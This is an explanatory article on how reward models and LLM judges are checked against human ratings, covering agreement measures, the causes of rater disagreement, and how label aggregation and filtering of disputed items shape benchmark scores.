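# Turning human ratings into a reference for evaluating reward models and LLM judges

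## What does it mean to say that a reward model agrees with people?

Reward models and LLM judges are programs that rate text in place of a person. Most of the text comes from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can produce many answers to the same request. Developers need to know which answers are better when they train a model, choose between two versions of it, and monitor it in use. This takes a huge number of ratings, and people are too slow and too expensive to supply them all. So developers build an automatic rater and check it against human ratings of a small sample of answers. They usually report the result as a single figure, such as 83% agreement with humans.

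A reward model's measured agreement with people depends on who gave the ratings, how the testers combined them, and which formula they used for the comparison. These details matter mainly because people often disagree about which answer is better, and then "agreement with people" can mean several different things.

### What the two kinds of rater do

A reward model gives a response a number. Developers train it on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, a response that somebody preferred ("chosen") and one that lost ("rejected"). Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, give the standard recipe, which turns scores into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula:

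P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 0.85 means a 70% chance that the higher-scoring response is chosen. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then use the scores to filter data, to pick the best of several responses, or to train a language model towards high-scoring responses through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

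An LLM judge is a language model prompted to rate responses, and it needs no special training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats: scoring a single response, say from 1 to 10; comparing two responses and naming the better one; or marking a response against a correct answer supplied with the question. Judges and reward models now overlap. *RRC* (2026) distinguishes reward models that output only a number from "generative" ones, which write out their assessment much as a judge does. Malik and colleagues ranked judges and reward models on one leaderboard, where a prompted general-purpose model scored highest, at 77.2%, half a point ahead of the best purpose-built reward model.

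Both kinds of rater have faults, so they need checking. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies and warns that judges may favour the first answer in a pair, longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, and the output of related models. On some tasks, raters can be checked without human opinion. For example, a short program can test whether a response avoids the letter u. Malik and colleagues built their benchmark around right and wrong answers partly because preference labels are subjective. Helpfulness, tone and toxicity can't be checked this way, so testers rely on human ratings.

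Human ratings can also be wrong. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two observers who share a prejudice may agree on something false. High agreement with people is therefore evidence that a model reproduces their ratings, but only indirect evidence that it rates well.

### The test, step by step

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, break the test into parts that most published checks share. The testers first choose N items to rate, such as single responses or pairs of responses to the same prompt. Each item comes with instructions and a fixed list of options, such as Yes and No for toxicity, or Win, Tie and Lose for a pair. Then K people rate each item, usually by picking exactly one option.

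Next the testers build the reference, which is whatever they will score the model against. They can pool the K ratings into one label, most often the majority's choice. Or they can keep the share of raters behind each option, which *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) treats as a probability distribution:

p(i) = (number of raters who chose option i) / K

Researchers call this list of shares a soft label. The testers can also keep the ratings separate and compare the model with each rater. Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that a single label makes sense for questions on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether an image contains a bird, but often makes no sense for whether a comment is toxic.

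Finally, the model rates the same items. The testers put its output into the same form as the reference, compute a score for each item, and average the scores. They can turn a reward model's two scores into a choice of the higher-scoring response, or into a probability using the Bradley–Terry formula. They can run a judge once to get a single verdict, or many times to get the share of runs that gave each verdict.

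### Measures that compare verdicts

The simplest measure is accuracy:

accuracy = (number of items where the model's choice equals the reference) / N

A reward model matches people on a preference pair when it scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Accuracy is the share of pairs where this happens, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 10. Random guessing gets 50% on pairs and 25% on the benchmark of Malik and colleagues, where most items have one good response and three bad ones.

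Small differences in accuracy may not be meaningful. In Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, one strong reward model scored from 76.4% to 77.6% on the same 985 prompts when testers changed only the number of prompts processed at once. The treatment of ties can change accuracy much more. *DualEval* (2026) reports two reward models at 73.9% and 57.3% on coding prompts, counting only pairs for which people picked a clear winner. Dropping ties also makes the task easier for people. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which human raters agreed with each other about 63% of the time with ties included and about 81% without them.

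Some agreement also comes from chance. Artstein and Poesio give the case of a collection in which 95% of items belong to one category. Two raters who hand out labels at random in those proportions will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aₒ is the observed agreement. Aₑ is the agreement expected if each rater used each label equally often as before but ignored the items when choosing labels. In a worked example from the same survey, two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70 of them. One uses "statement" 30% of the time and the other 40%, so Aₑ = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35.

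Kappa rewards telling items apart. A judge that gives every item the same verdict gets a kappa of 0, however common that verdict is among the human ratings, because its observed and expected agreement are equal. Li and colleagues mention a study with 80% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.59, which they attribute to one rating category dominating the data.

Kappa in its original form compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha takes any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings, and works on scales as well as categories. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

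α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings paired at random from the whole collection. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers agree on six of ten yes-or-no items, but their alpha is only 0.095 because most of their answers were "no" and they would be expected to agree on more than half the items by chance.

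The tester also decides how much each kind of disagreement counts. On a numerical scale, the squared difference is a natural choice, so 1 against 5 counts 16 times as much as 4 against 5. For one set of ratings by four observers, Krippendorff gets an alpha of 0.743 when every mismatch counts the same and 0.849 with squared differences.

When ratings are numbers, testers often report a correlation. Pearson's version is

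r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where xᵢ is the model's score for item i, yᵢ is the human score (usually a mean over raters), and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all items. Spearman's version does the same with ranks. Correlation rewards a model whose scores rise and fall with the human ones, and ignores any constant offset. A judge that gives every response exactly two points more than the raters do has a correlation of 1 and never once matches their score. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore uses correlation only as a first screen and goes on to kappa.

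These measures don't share a scale. In the healthcare review, agreement rates ran from 0.66 to 0.96, kappas from 0.59 to 0.88 and correlations from 0.40 to 0.94, each from a different subset of studies. But *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) computed Pearson correlation, kappa and alpha for the same judges and found broadly similar patterns. Perhaps the choice among these three measures matters less for ranking judges than for deciding whether any judge is good enough.

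### Measures that compare spreads

If the reference is a soft label, the tester has two lists of shares to compare, p for the people and q for the model. Total variation distance adds up the differences:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

It runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with no overlap, and equals the share of votes that would have to change to make the two lists match. Without the ½, every value doubles, so a reader needs to know which convention a paper follows.

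A distance also needs a baseline for comparison, as *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) argues. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports a distance of 0.49 between a group of models and the human labellers. That is slightly more than the average distance of 0.45 between two groups of humans when the researchers repeatedly split the labellers, and well below the 0.75 for randomised model labels.

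Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses ratios:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose a forecaster uses the model's shares to predict what the next human rater will choose. KL measures how much worse the forecaster does, on average, than someone who knows the true shares. It penalizes a model for putting too little probability on an option that people choose, and the penalty has no upper limit. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) contrasts this with total variation, which levels off once two distributions are far apart. Cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, differs from KL by an amount that depends only on the human shares, so it ranks models in the same order.

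Swapping p and q in the KL formula gives a different number, and can give a different winner. Guerdan and colleagues, choosing among five judges on a set of online comments rated for toxicity, ended up with Claude Sonnet 3.5 when they took KL in one direction and Mistral Small when they took it in the other. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each list with the midpoint m = ½(p + q):

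JSD = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

It's the same in both directions and always finite.

### Seven raters out of ten

Ten people compare two responses to a prompt, A and B, and seven prefer A. One LLM judge picks A on every run. Another picks A on 70% of its runs and B on the rest.

| Measure | Judge that always says A | Judge that says A 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 100% | 70% |
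| Accuracy against individual raters | 70% | 58% |
| Total variation distance (sum without the ½) | 0.3 (0.6) | 0 (0) |
| KL divergence from the human shares | infinite | 0 |

The constant judge always matches the majority. It matches a randomly picked rater 70% of the time, which is the best any judge can do on this item. Its shares are 100% and 0%, while the raters' are 70% and 30%, so the absolute differences are 0.3 each, and half their sum is 0.3. The varying judge reproduces the human split exactly but agrees with a random rater only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, so which judge is better depends on the measure.

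The KL divergence is infinite because three people chose response B and the constant judge never does, so the formula divides 0.3 by zero. Testers avoid this by smoothing, which means adding a small amount to every count. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) adds 10⁻⁹. If the constant judge ran ten times, adding 10⁻⁹ would give a divergence of about 6.3 (in natural logarithms), while adding 1 would give 0.25 for the same judge. An average KL over many items can therefore depend heavily on a few one-sided verdicts and the arbitrary amount added to the counts.

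Kappa and alpha need more than one item. If 100 items all split 7–3 for A, both judges would have an expected kappa of 0 against the individual raters, because neither judge distinguishes one item from another.

Real LLM judges sometimes behave much like the constant judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the votes of nine LLMs with those of 100 people per item, on a task with three possible labels. The total variation distance between the LLMs' votes and the people's averaged 0.192 on the third of items where people agreed most and 0.345 on the third where they agreed least. This increase would be expected if the models mostly chose the same answer even when people were divided.

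The example also took its ten raters as given. If the testers had asked only three people from the same population, the majority would have chosen B about 22% of the time, and the constant judge would then have scored 0% on this item. Money spent on more raters per item can't be spent on more items, and *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) offers a way to estimate the right balance before collecting more data. The result also depends on who the raters are. If the prompt was a medical question and the three who chose B were the only nurses in the group, recruiting more nurses might have reversed the majority. Measured agreement can also depend on whether the ratings are pooled or kept separate. Li and colleagues describe a study in which the same judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of the experts 51% of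 the time.

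## Why do raters disagree, and how much of it is error?

Three of the ten raters in the last example preferred response B. One may have clicked the wrong button. Another may have taken "more helpful" to mean warmer, when the testers meant better informed. The prompt may have been vague, so that some people thought only B answered it. Or all three may have read carefully and prefer shorter answers. The testers can't tell from the 7–3 split alone which of these happened.

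Disagreement has at least four sources: slips and inattention, unclear instructions, an underspecified prompt, and real differences of taste or value. Other lists are similar. Leonardelli and Tonelli (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, mention sloppiness, missing context and subjectivity. Plank prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the two views can't both hold.

How much of the disagreement is error depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, treat disagreement over how many times a name appears in a document as a mistake, but expect reasonable people to differ over whether a remark is sexist. Disagreement over chatbot responses can involve both error and taste, since a response can contain a plain factual mistake and also be too long for some raters.

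### Why only slips average out

Suppose everyone would choose A on a careful reading, but each rater independently picks B by mistake 20% of the time. A majority of three raters is then wrong about 10% of the time, a majority of five 6%, and a majority of eleven 1%. When disagreement comes from independent mistakes like these, testers can make the majority label more reliable by collecting more ratings.

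Now suppose no rater makes a mistake, and 30% of people really prefer B. Adding raters will bring the observed split closer to 70–30, but it won't remove the disagreement. If the testers record A as the correct answer, they are siding with the majority, which may be a sensible policy but doesn't correct anyone's mistake. Adding raters doesn't fix unclear instructions either. If 30% of raters take "helpful" to mean "warm", a larger sample only measures more precisely how many people misread the question, and the testers need to rewrite it. If the prompt is vague, they need to add the missing detail or accept that there are two good answers.

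Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put part of this into a formula. When rater i labels item j on occasion t, the label is

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the item's true value, βⱼ is error from the item itself (such as ambiguous wording), ρᵢ is the rater's stable tendency, and σᵢⱼₜ is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. In one of their examples, a rater with medical knowledge twice marks a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as true, and a rater without it twice marks the claim as false. That difference comes from ρᵢ. If a rater accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is and rejects it the next time, the change comes from σᵢⱼₜ.

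If K people each rate an item once, and their tendencies (ρ) and slips (σ) are independent and average zero, the variance of the mean rating is (Var ρ + Var σ) / K. If one person rates it T times, the variance is Var ρ + Var σ / T. Repeating the question to one person reduces only the variance from slips. Recruiting more people also reduces the variance from ρ, but if ρ is taste, the mean rating reflects the average taste of the people recruited. Neither repeating the question nor recruiting more people removes β. For tasks such as rating hate speech, Chew and colleagues offer a second version of the model, in which the true value can differ between raters.

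Even slips average out across raters only when they are independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could push many raters' judgements in the same direction. If so, adding raters from the same workforce would reproduce the shift. This is a hypothesis they have not yet tested.

### How often people diverge over chatbot responses

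For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets whose creators had previously released only pooled labels. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four people compared each pair and said whether one response was significantly better, slightly better, or no better than the other. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point gap between a rater's scores for the two responses as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

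A pair of responses counts as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one rater had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Cohen's kappa, weighted so that large disagreements count more than small ones, is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The original public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the examples with high disagreement, so anyone who relied on it would have underestimated how often the raters differed.

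The rates alone can't show how much of this disagreement is real, because one dissenter out of four is enough to make a pair diverge. If all four raters preferred A, but each picked B by mistake 10% of the time, 1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴ = 34% of pairs would still have a split vote. Better evidence of real disagreement is that raters significantly preferred opposite responses on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. A mistake could produce that too, but it would have to be a large one.

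To look for causes, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed ten categories:

| Cause of divergence | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
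| Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes of disagreement. Length is the most common cause. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and raters split. Zhang and colleagues' example of an underspecified prompt is "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One model described itself as a database server, and another displayed a command prompt. Refusals matter more in MultiPref, perhaps because some of its prompts come from a collection that Anthropic built to study harmful requests.

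Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new diverging pairs from each dataset to test whether they assigned the same causes. When the whole set of causes had to match, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. With partial credit for overlapping sets, alpha was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. That is reasonable agreement for a task with ten overlapping categories.

Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as length, complexity and vague prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements, and conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than rater error. The conclusion is plausible but goes further than the evidence. Their taxonomy has no category for a careless rater. The "mistakes" row refers to mistakes in the responses, but it may include some rater errors, since raters can disagree because one of them overlooked a false statement.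 The researchers also inferred the causes themselves without asking the raters, so the validation shows that three readers can agree on a likely reason for a disagreement, but not that it was the rater's reason.

Another problem is that they categorized only diverging pairs. Two chatbot responses nearly always differ in length or layout, so a reader could probably find such differences in many pairs on which all four raters agreed. It would help to know how often "length" turns up in those pairs.

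### What happens when the same person rates twice

A direct way to look for slips is to show people the same item again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to notes about the participant and one without. Three days later, ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of them (68%). The preference held in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where it was originally strong, and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where it was slight.

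With so few comparisons, the gap between 74% and 59% could be chance, although it makes sense that people would change their answers more often when their preference is weak. The 24 changes include both full reversals and moves to "about the same", and the paper doesn't report how many there were of each.

As a rough estimate, suppose all 24 changes were reversals, and that each person has a fixed preference and reports the wrong one with probability e. Then (1 − e)² + e² = 0.68, so e = 0.2. Four such raters who all truly preferred the same response would produce a split vote on 59% of pairs, well above the 39% in MultiPref. This surely exaggerates the role of error, because some changes were probably moves to a tie. The ten people, who were judging responses about their own lives, also may not resemble MultiPref's raters. Still, ordinary inconsistency could account for a good part of the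 divergence that Zhang and colleagues attribute to taste. Having the same four people rate each divided MultiPref pair again would test this.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did something similar for a different task in *VariErr NLI*. Four raters read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. They could give more than one label and had to explain each in a sentence. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations for each item, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error only if none of the raters who had chosen it still thought their own explanation made sense.

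The raters upheld 88.6% of their own label–explanation pairs. Counting each label once per item, 129 of the 878 labels (15%) were errors. One item asked whether a newspaper preprint can cost as much as $5, given that the price might be as low as 5 or 6 cents. The four raters had used all three labels, but only "neither" remained after the review. Across the dataset, removing every label its rater did not uphold raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50 and lowered the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50.

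Errors were common, but a lot of variation remained without them. The researchers deliberately chose items on which earlier raters had disagreed, so the error rate may not carry over to an ordinary sample. Raters also saw each other's explanations in the second round. Some may have changed their minds because another rater had a better argument, and it's debatable whether their first ratings should count as errors.

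### Do inconsistent raters change the result?

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case against assuming that ratings show what people really prefer. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The paper draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions even when they had no opinion, or formed one on the spot.

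Ghafouri and colleagues' first test uses PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. They found 44 cases where the same person gave identical responses from the same model to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had no real preference to report, and that in 14 the rater had constructed one from whatever consideration came to mind.

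Those are shares of the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common inconsistency is. The paper's figures for that are hard to reconcile. In its main analysis, 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%) were inconsistent, but in an appendix check at the same similarity threshold, about 24,000 of 44,000 (55%) were. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved an identical response, and different responses can deserve different scores.

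A second test is whether raters score a prompt differently when it is reworded. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), the same 100 people rated 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of these prompts that they considered equivalent, and found that raters' two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a rephrased version. The percentage is a rough guide at best, because there were only three pairs and one researcher decided what counted as equivalent.

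The paper's most relevant result for references is that removing the less consistent half of raters flipped the majority harm label for 17 of 150 prompts, or 11%. In this test, described in the appendix, the researchers split the raters at the median of an inconsistency score, repeatedly drew five from each half, and compared their majority labels with those from the full pool. Keeping only the less consistent half flipped 11 prompts, or 7%. The abstract states that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of labels, but that figure probably comes from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

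The shift of over 13 points in mean ratings mentioned in the abstract is the gap between the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

An 11% change would still matter to anyone using the labels, but it may not reflect unstable opinions. The inconsistency score compares how widely a person's ratings vary across different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, with how widely random sets of that person's ratings vary. Nobody rated the same prompt twice. The prompts deliberately range from benign to plainly harmful, so a careful rater's scores should vary, while a rater who gives 95 or more to nearly everything on a serious theme will look consistent. This could help explain why the "consistent" raters were also harsher. The researchers didn't test a random half of the raters, which might also have flipped some borderline prompts.

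### What repeat ratings can and cannot distinguish

Having people rate the same items more than once separates variation within a person from variation between people. If Ana picks response A both times and Ben picks response B both times, their disagreement is unlikely to be due to a slip. If Ben switches to A the second time, the original disagreement may have been due to one.

| Source of disagreement | Same rater, asked again | Effect of more raters | Remedy |
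|---|---|---|---|
| Slip or inattention | Often changes | Fades from the pooled label | More ratings, attention checks |
| Unclear instructions | Usually the same | Measures the mix of readings | Rewrite the instructions |
| Underspecified prompt | May go either way | Measures the mix of readings | Add context, or accept both |
| Taste or value | Usually the same | Measures the split in the population | Record the split |

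Three of the four rows can look alike in a repeat test. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that if one rater always reads "helpful" in the instructions as "informative" and another always reads it as "emotionally supportive", both will be perfectly consistent. To tell such a difference in interpretation from a difference in values, testers have to ask for reasons, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, or interview raters about how they understood the question.

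Raters may also change their answers for several reasons when they judge the same pair again. Someone who picks A three times out of four may be careless, or may like A only slightly more than B. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a slight preference can be worth learning from. A rater might also find both responses acceptable and pick one arbitrarily because the form requires a choice. If the rater remembers their first answer, repeating it is weaker evidence that their judgment is consistent.

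Even so, repeating items costs little. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, for 15 to 20 repeats per person, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. That many repeats is enough to identify people who answer more or less at random and to estimate how much slips contribute to the total disagreement.

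### Guidelines decide what counts as a mistake

Whether a dissenting rater is wrong depends on what the testers asked for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive guidelines, which give raters a rule to apply, from descriptive guidelines, which invite their own opinions. A social media company enforcing a hate speech policy needs the prescriptive kind, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs the descriptive kind.

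Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Its members agreed 73.9% of the time on average, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for many raters) of 0.20. A group given detailed criteria for hate speech agreed 93.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. A control group given only a short definition agreed 72.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15, so high agreement required the detailed criteria.

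The experiment also gives a rough upper limit on how much disagreement comes from slips. Raters in the prescriptive group disagreed about 6% of the time, including disagreements caused by gaps in the guidelines as well as slips. If raters in the descriptive group were equally careful, slips could account for at most about a quarter of their 26% disagreement. The share could well be higher for preference data, because detailed rules may have made people pay more attention and labelling a short post is easier than comparing two long responses. But on this task, most of the disagreement came from what people thought or how they understood the question.

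Under prescriptive guidelines, disagreement means that a rater misapplied the rule or that the rule doesn't cover the case. Both are problems to fix, so kappa is a useful, if noisy, measure of data quality. Under descriptive guidelines, differences of opinion are part of what the testers want to measure. Raters still make mistakes, but a low kappa doesn't distinguish careless raters from a divisive subject.

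Prescriptive guidelines can also lead raters to agree on the wrong answer. Kraus and Kroll recount a study of television violence in which researchers worked hard to make their raters agree. The study ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, and although its raters were consistent, few viewers would have agreed with them.

Preference data often mixes the two approaches. MultiPref's raters said which response they preferred, so their ratings are opinions. A tester who takes the majority's choice as the correct answer, and marks a reward model wrong when its choice matches the minority's, is treating those opinions as attempts to apply a rule. If developers want one particular answer, such as favoring a response that asks for clarification over one that guesses, they can say so in the guidelines before collecting the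 ratings. A rater who then picks the guess has made a mistake, and more raters or better training can correct it.

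## How are several ratings turned into one label, and how stable is it?

Clear guidelines reduce disagreement but rarely end it, and most testers still want one label per item. The rule they use to get it can decide which response wins. Suppose three people score two responses from 1 to 5:

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.3 | 3 |
| Response B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 | 4 |

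Response A has the higher mean, but response B has the higher median. B also wins a majority vote, because Ben and Cleo both scored it above A. A tester who drops items with widely spread scores would drop this pair, since B's scores run from 1 to 4. So a reward model that prefers B could be marked right, marked wrong or not tested on this pair, depending on the rule.

### Votes and averages

A majority vote always produces a winner when an odd number of raters choose between two options, but it may not when the number of raters is even or there is a third option. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) defines the majority label as the one that at least half of the raters assigned, so both options win a 2–2 vote. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark about how AI agents handle risk, three people labelled each of 243 items. They were unanimous on 165, split two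 to one on 67, and gave three different labels on 11. Reviewers then settled the unresolved cases.

A vote gives a slight preference the same weight as a strong one. Ana put A three points ahead of B, while Ben and Cleo each put B one point ahead. The mean takes the size of these gaps into account, but one careless score can change the result. The median is less affected by careless scores, so it gives the better answer if Ana's 1 was a slip. But if she noticed a dangerous error that Ben and Cleo missed, the median discards the most useful score in the table. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of AI role play, uses the majority for categories and the median for graded answers.

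The choice of rule also affects which judges score well. The best single guess at a set of ratings is the mean if the tester penalizes squared errors, the median if absolute errors, and the most common rating if only exact matches count. A judge whose scores track the mean will score worse against median labels, especially when the ratings are skewed.

### Discussion and expert review

Testers can also ask a more senior person to settle disputes. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark of models that judge whether an AI agent completed a task on a computer. Three graduate students independently marked each of 1,128 recorded runs as a success or a failure and wrote down their reasons. They agreed unanimously on 75% of the runs, and two senior reviewers examined the other 282 together and decided each label. The review also removed 109 runs with quality problems,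 leaving 1,019.

Senior review works well when a second look can settle the question, such as whether the agent saved the file. When the question is which of two poems is better, senior review only adds two more opinions and lets them outrank the first three.

In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used discussion among annotators to check labels from language models. Each item is a set of two to four long research reports on the same question. Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3-mini scored the reports, mostly against detailed marking schemes, and the scores determined the ranking. Three PhD-level annotators then ranked the reports independently. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussing their differences. The researchers dropped sets where the annotators couldn't reach a consensus or where their assessment completely contradicted the models' scores.

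Part of the rise from 63% to 85% is probably a real improvement, since someone who overlooked a false claim in a long report can learn about it from a colleague. But people may also defer to whoever argues most confidently, and after a discussion their ratings are no longer independent. The 85% therefore doesn't predict how often three new annotators would reach the same labels. The researchers could measure this by having two panels discuss the same reports separately and comparing their conclusions.

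The researchers also dropped the clearest conflicts between people and the language models during the human check, so few of the remaining labels are ones where people overruled the models. This may help judges that resemble the models used to produce the labels. Liu and colleagues reply that neither of the two main scoring models was among the 19 they tested, and that reward models of a different design ranked consistently across the subsets. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which belongs to the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest average score (78.9%). GPT-4.1, which had helped to score some of the reports at an early stage, had the highest score on pairs (91.9%). It scored only 60.1% at picking the best of three reports, so any advantage was uneven at best.

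In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) derived all their labels from one language model's assessments. When they rebuilt the labels from other models' assessments, 91.7% of the preferences kept their direction and 1.2% reversed. The labels are stable, but this doesn't establish that lawyers would agree with them.

### Discarding disputed items

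Many benchmark builders drop the items on which raters disagree. In *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), three PhD students labeled each pair in Omni-RewardBench, which covers text, images, audio, video and 3D objects. Each pair has a written criterion for comparison. The researchers discarded 23% of items because the criterion was invalid and then 15% because the preferences conflicted, which left 3,725 pairs.

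Other benchmarks use similar filters. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well judges assess whether responses follow instructions, kept a pair only if two people both found the proposed preference correct and unambiguous. *LSR-Ben* (2026) had three people look for the first mistake in a chain of reasoning. It checked disputed items a second time and dropped those that still had three different answers. It discarded about 15% of items overall.

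In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) combined several filters. They collected three ratings for each response, and two more if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points on a five-point scale. Responses averaged 3.41 ratings, so about one in five needed the extra two. They kept the three ratings that agreed most, and their contractor removed raters who often disagreed with others. They then dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. In total, they and the contractor excluded about half of the ratings. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706 and then to 0.791.

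Clearer guidelines account for some of the first increase, but keeping only the ratings that agree most would raise kappa even if the ratings were meaningless. If five people tossed a coin for each item instead of reading it, at least three coins would always land the same way. The three closest ratings would then be unanimous on every item, and kappa would be 1.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) report how much filtering alone can raise agreement between raters. Three to five people compared each pair of HelpSteer2 responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. Kappa for the raw ratings was 0.489. The researchers kept the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where these still differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. They then averaged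 the three ratings, rounded the result, and dropped the 22% of pairs that came out at 0, which raised kappa to 0.878 without any rater changing an answer. In one of their examples, a dropped pair has ratings of −1, −1 and 1, which a majority vote would have recorded as a win for the first response.

Discarding disputed items also tends to raise models' scores, because models often fail on the items that divide people. Sun and colleagues put 284 of their runs into a harder subset, mostly runs on which the first three raters had split. From each judge's accuracy on the full set and on this subset, one can work out its accuracy on the other 735 runs:

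| Judge | All 1,019 runs | 284 hard runs | Other 735 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 67.3% | 98.1% |
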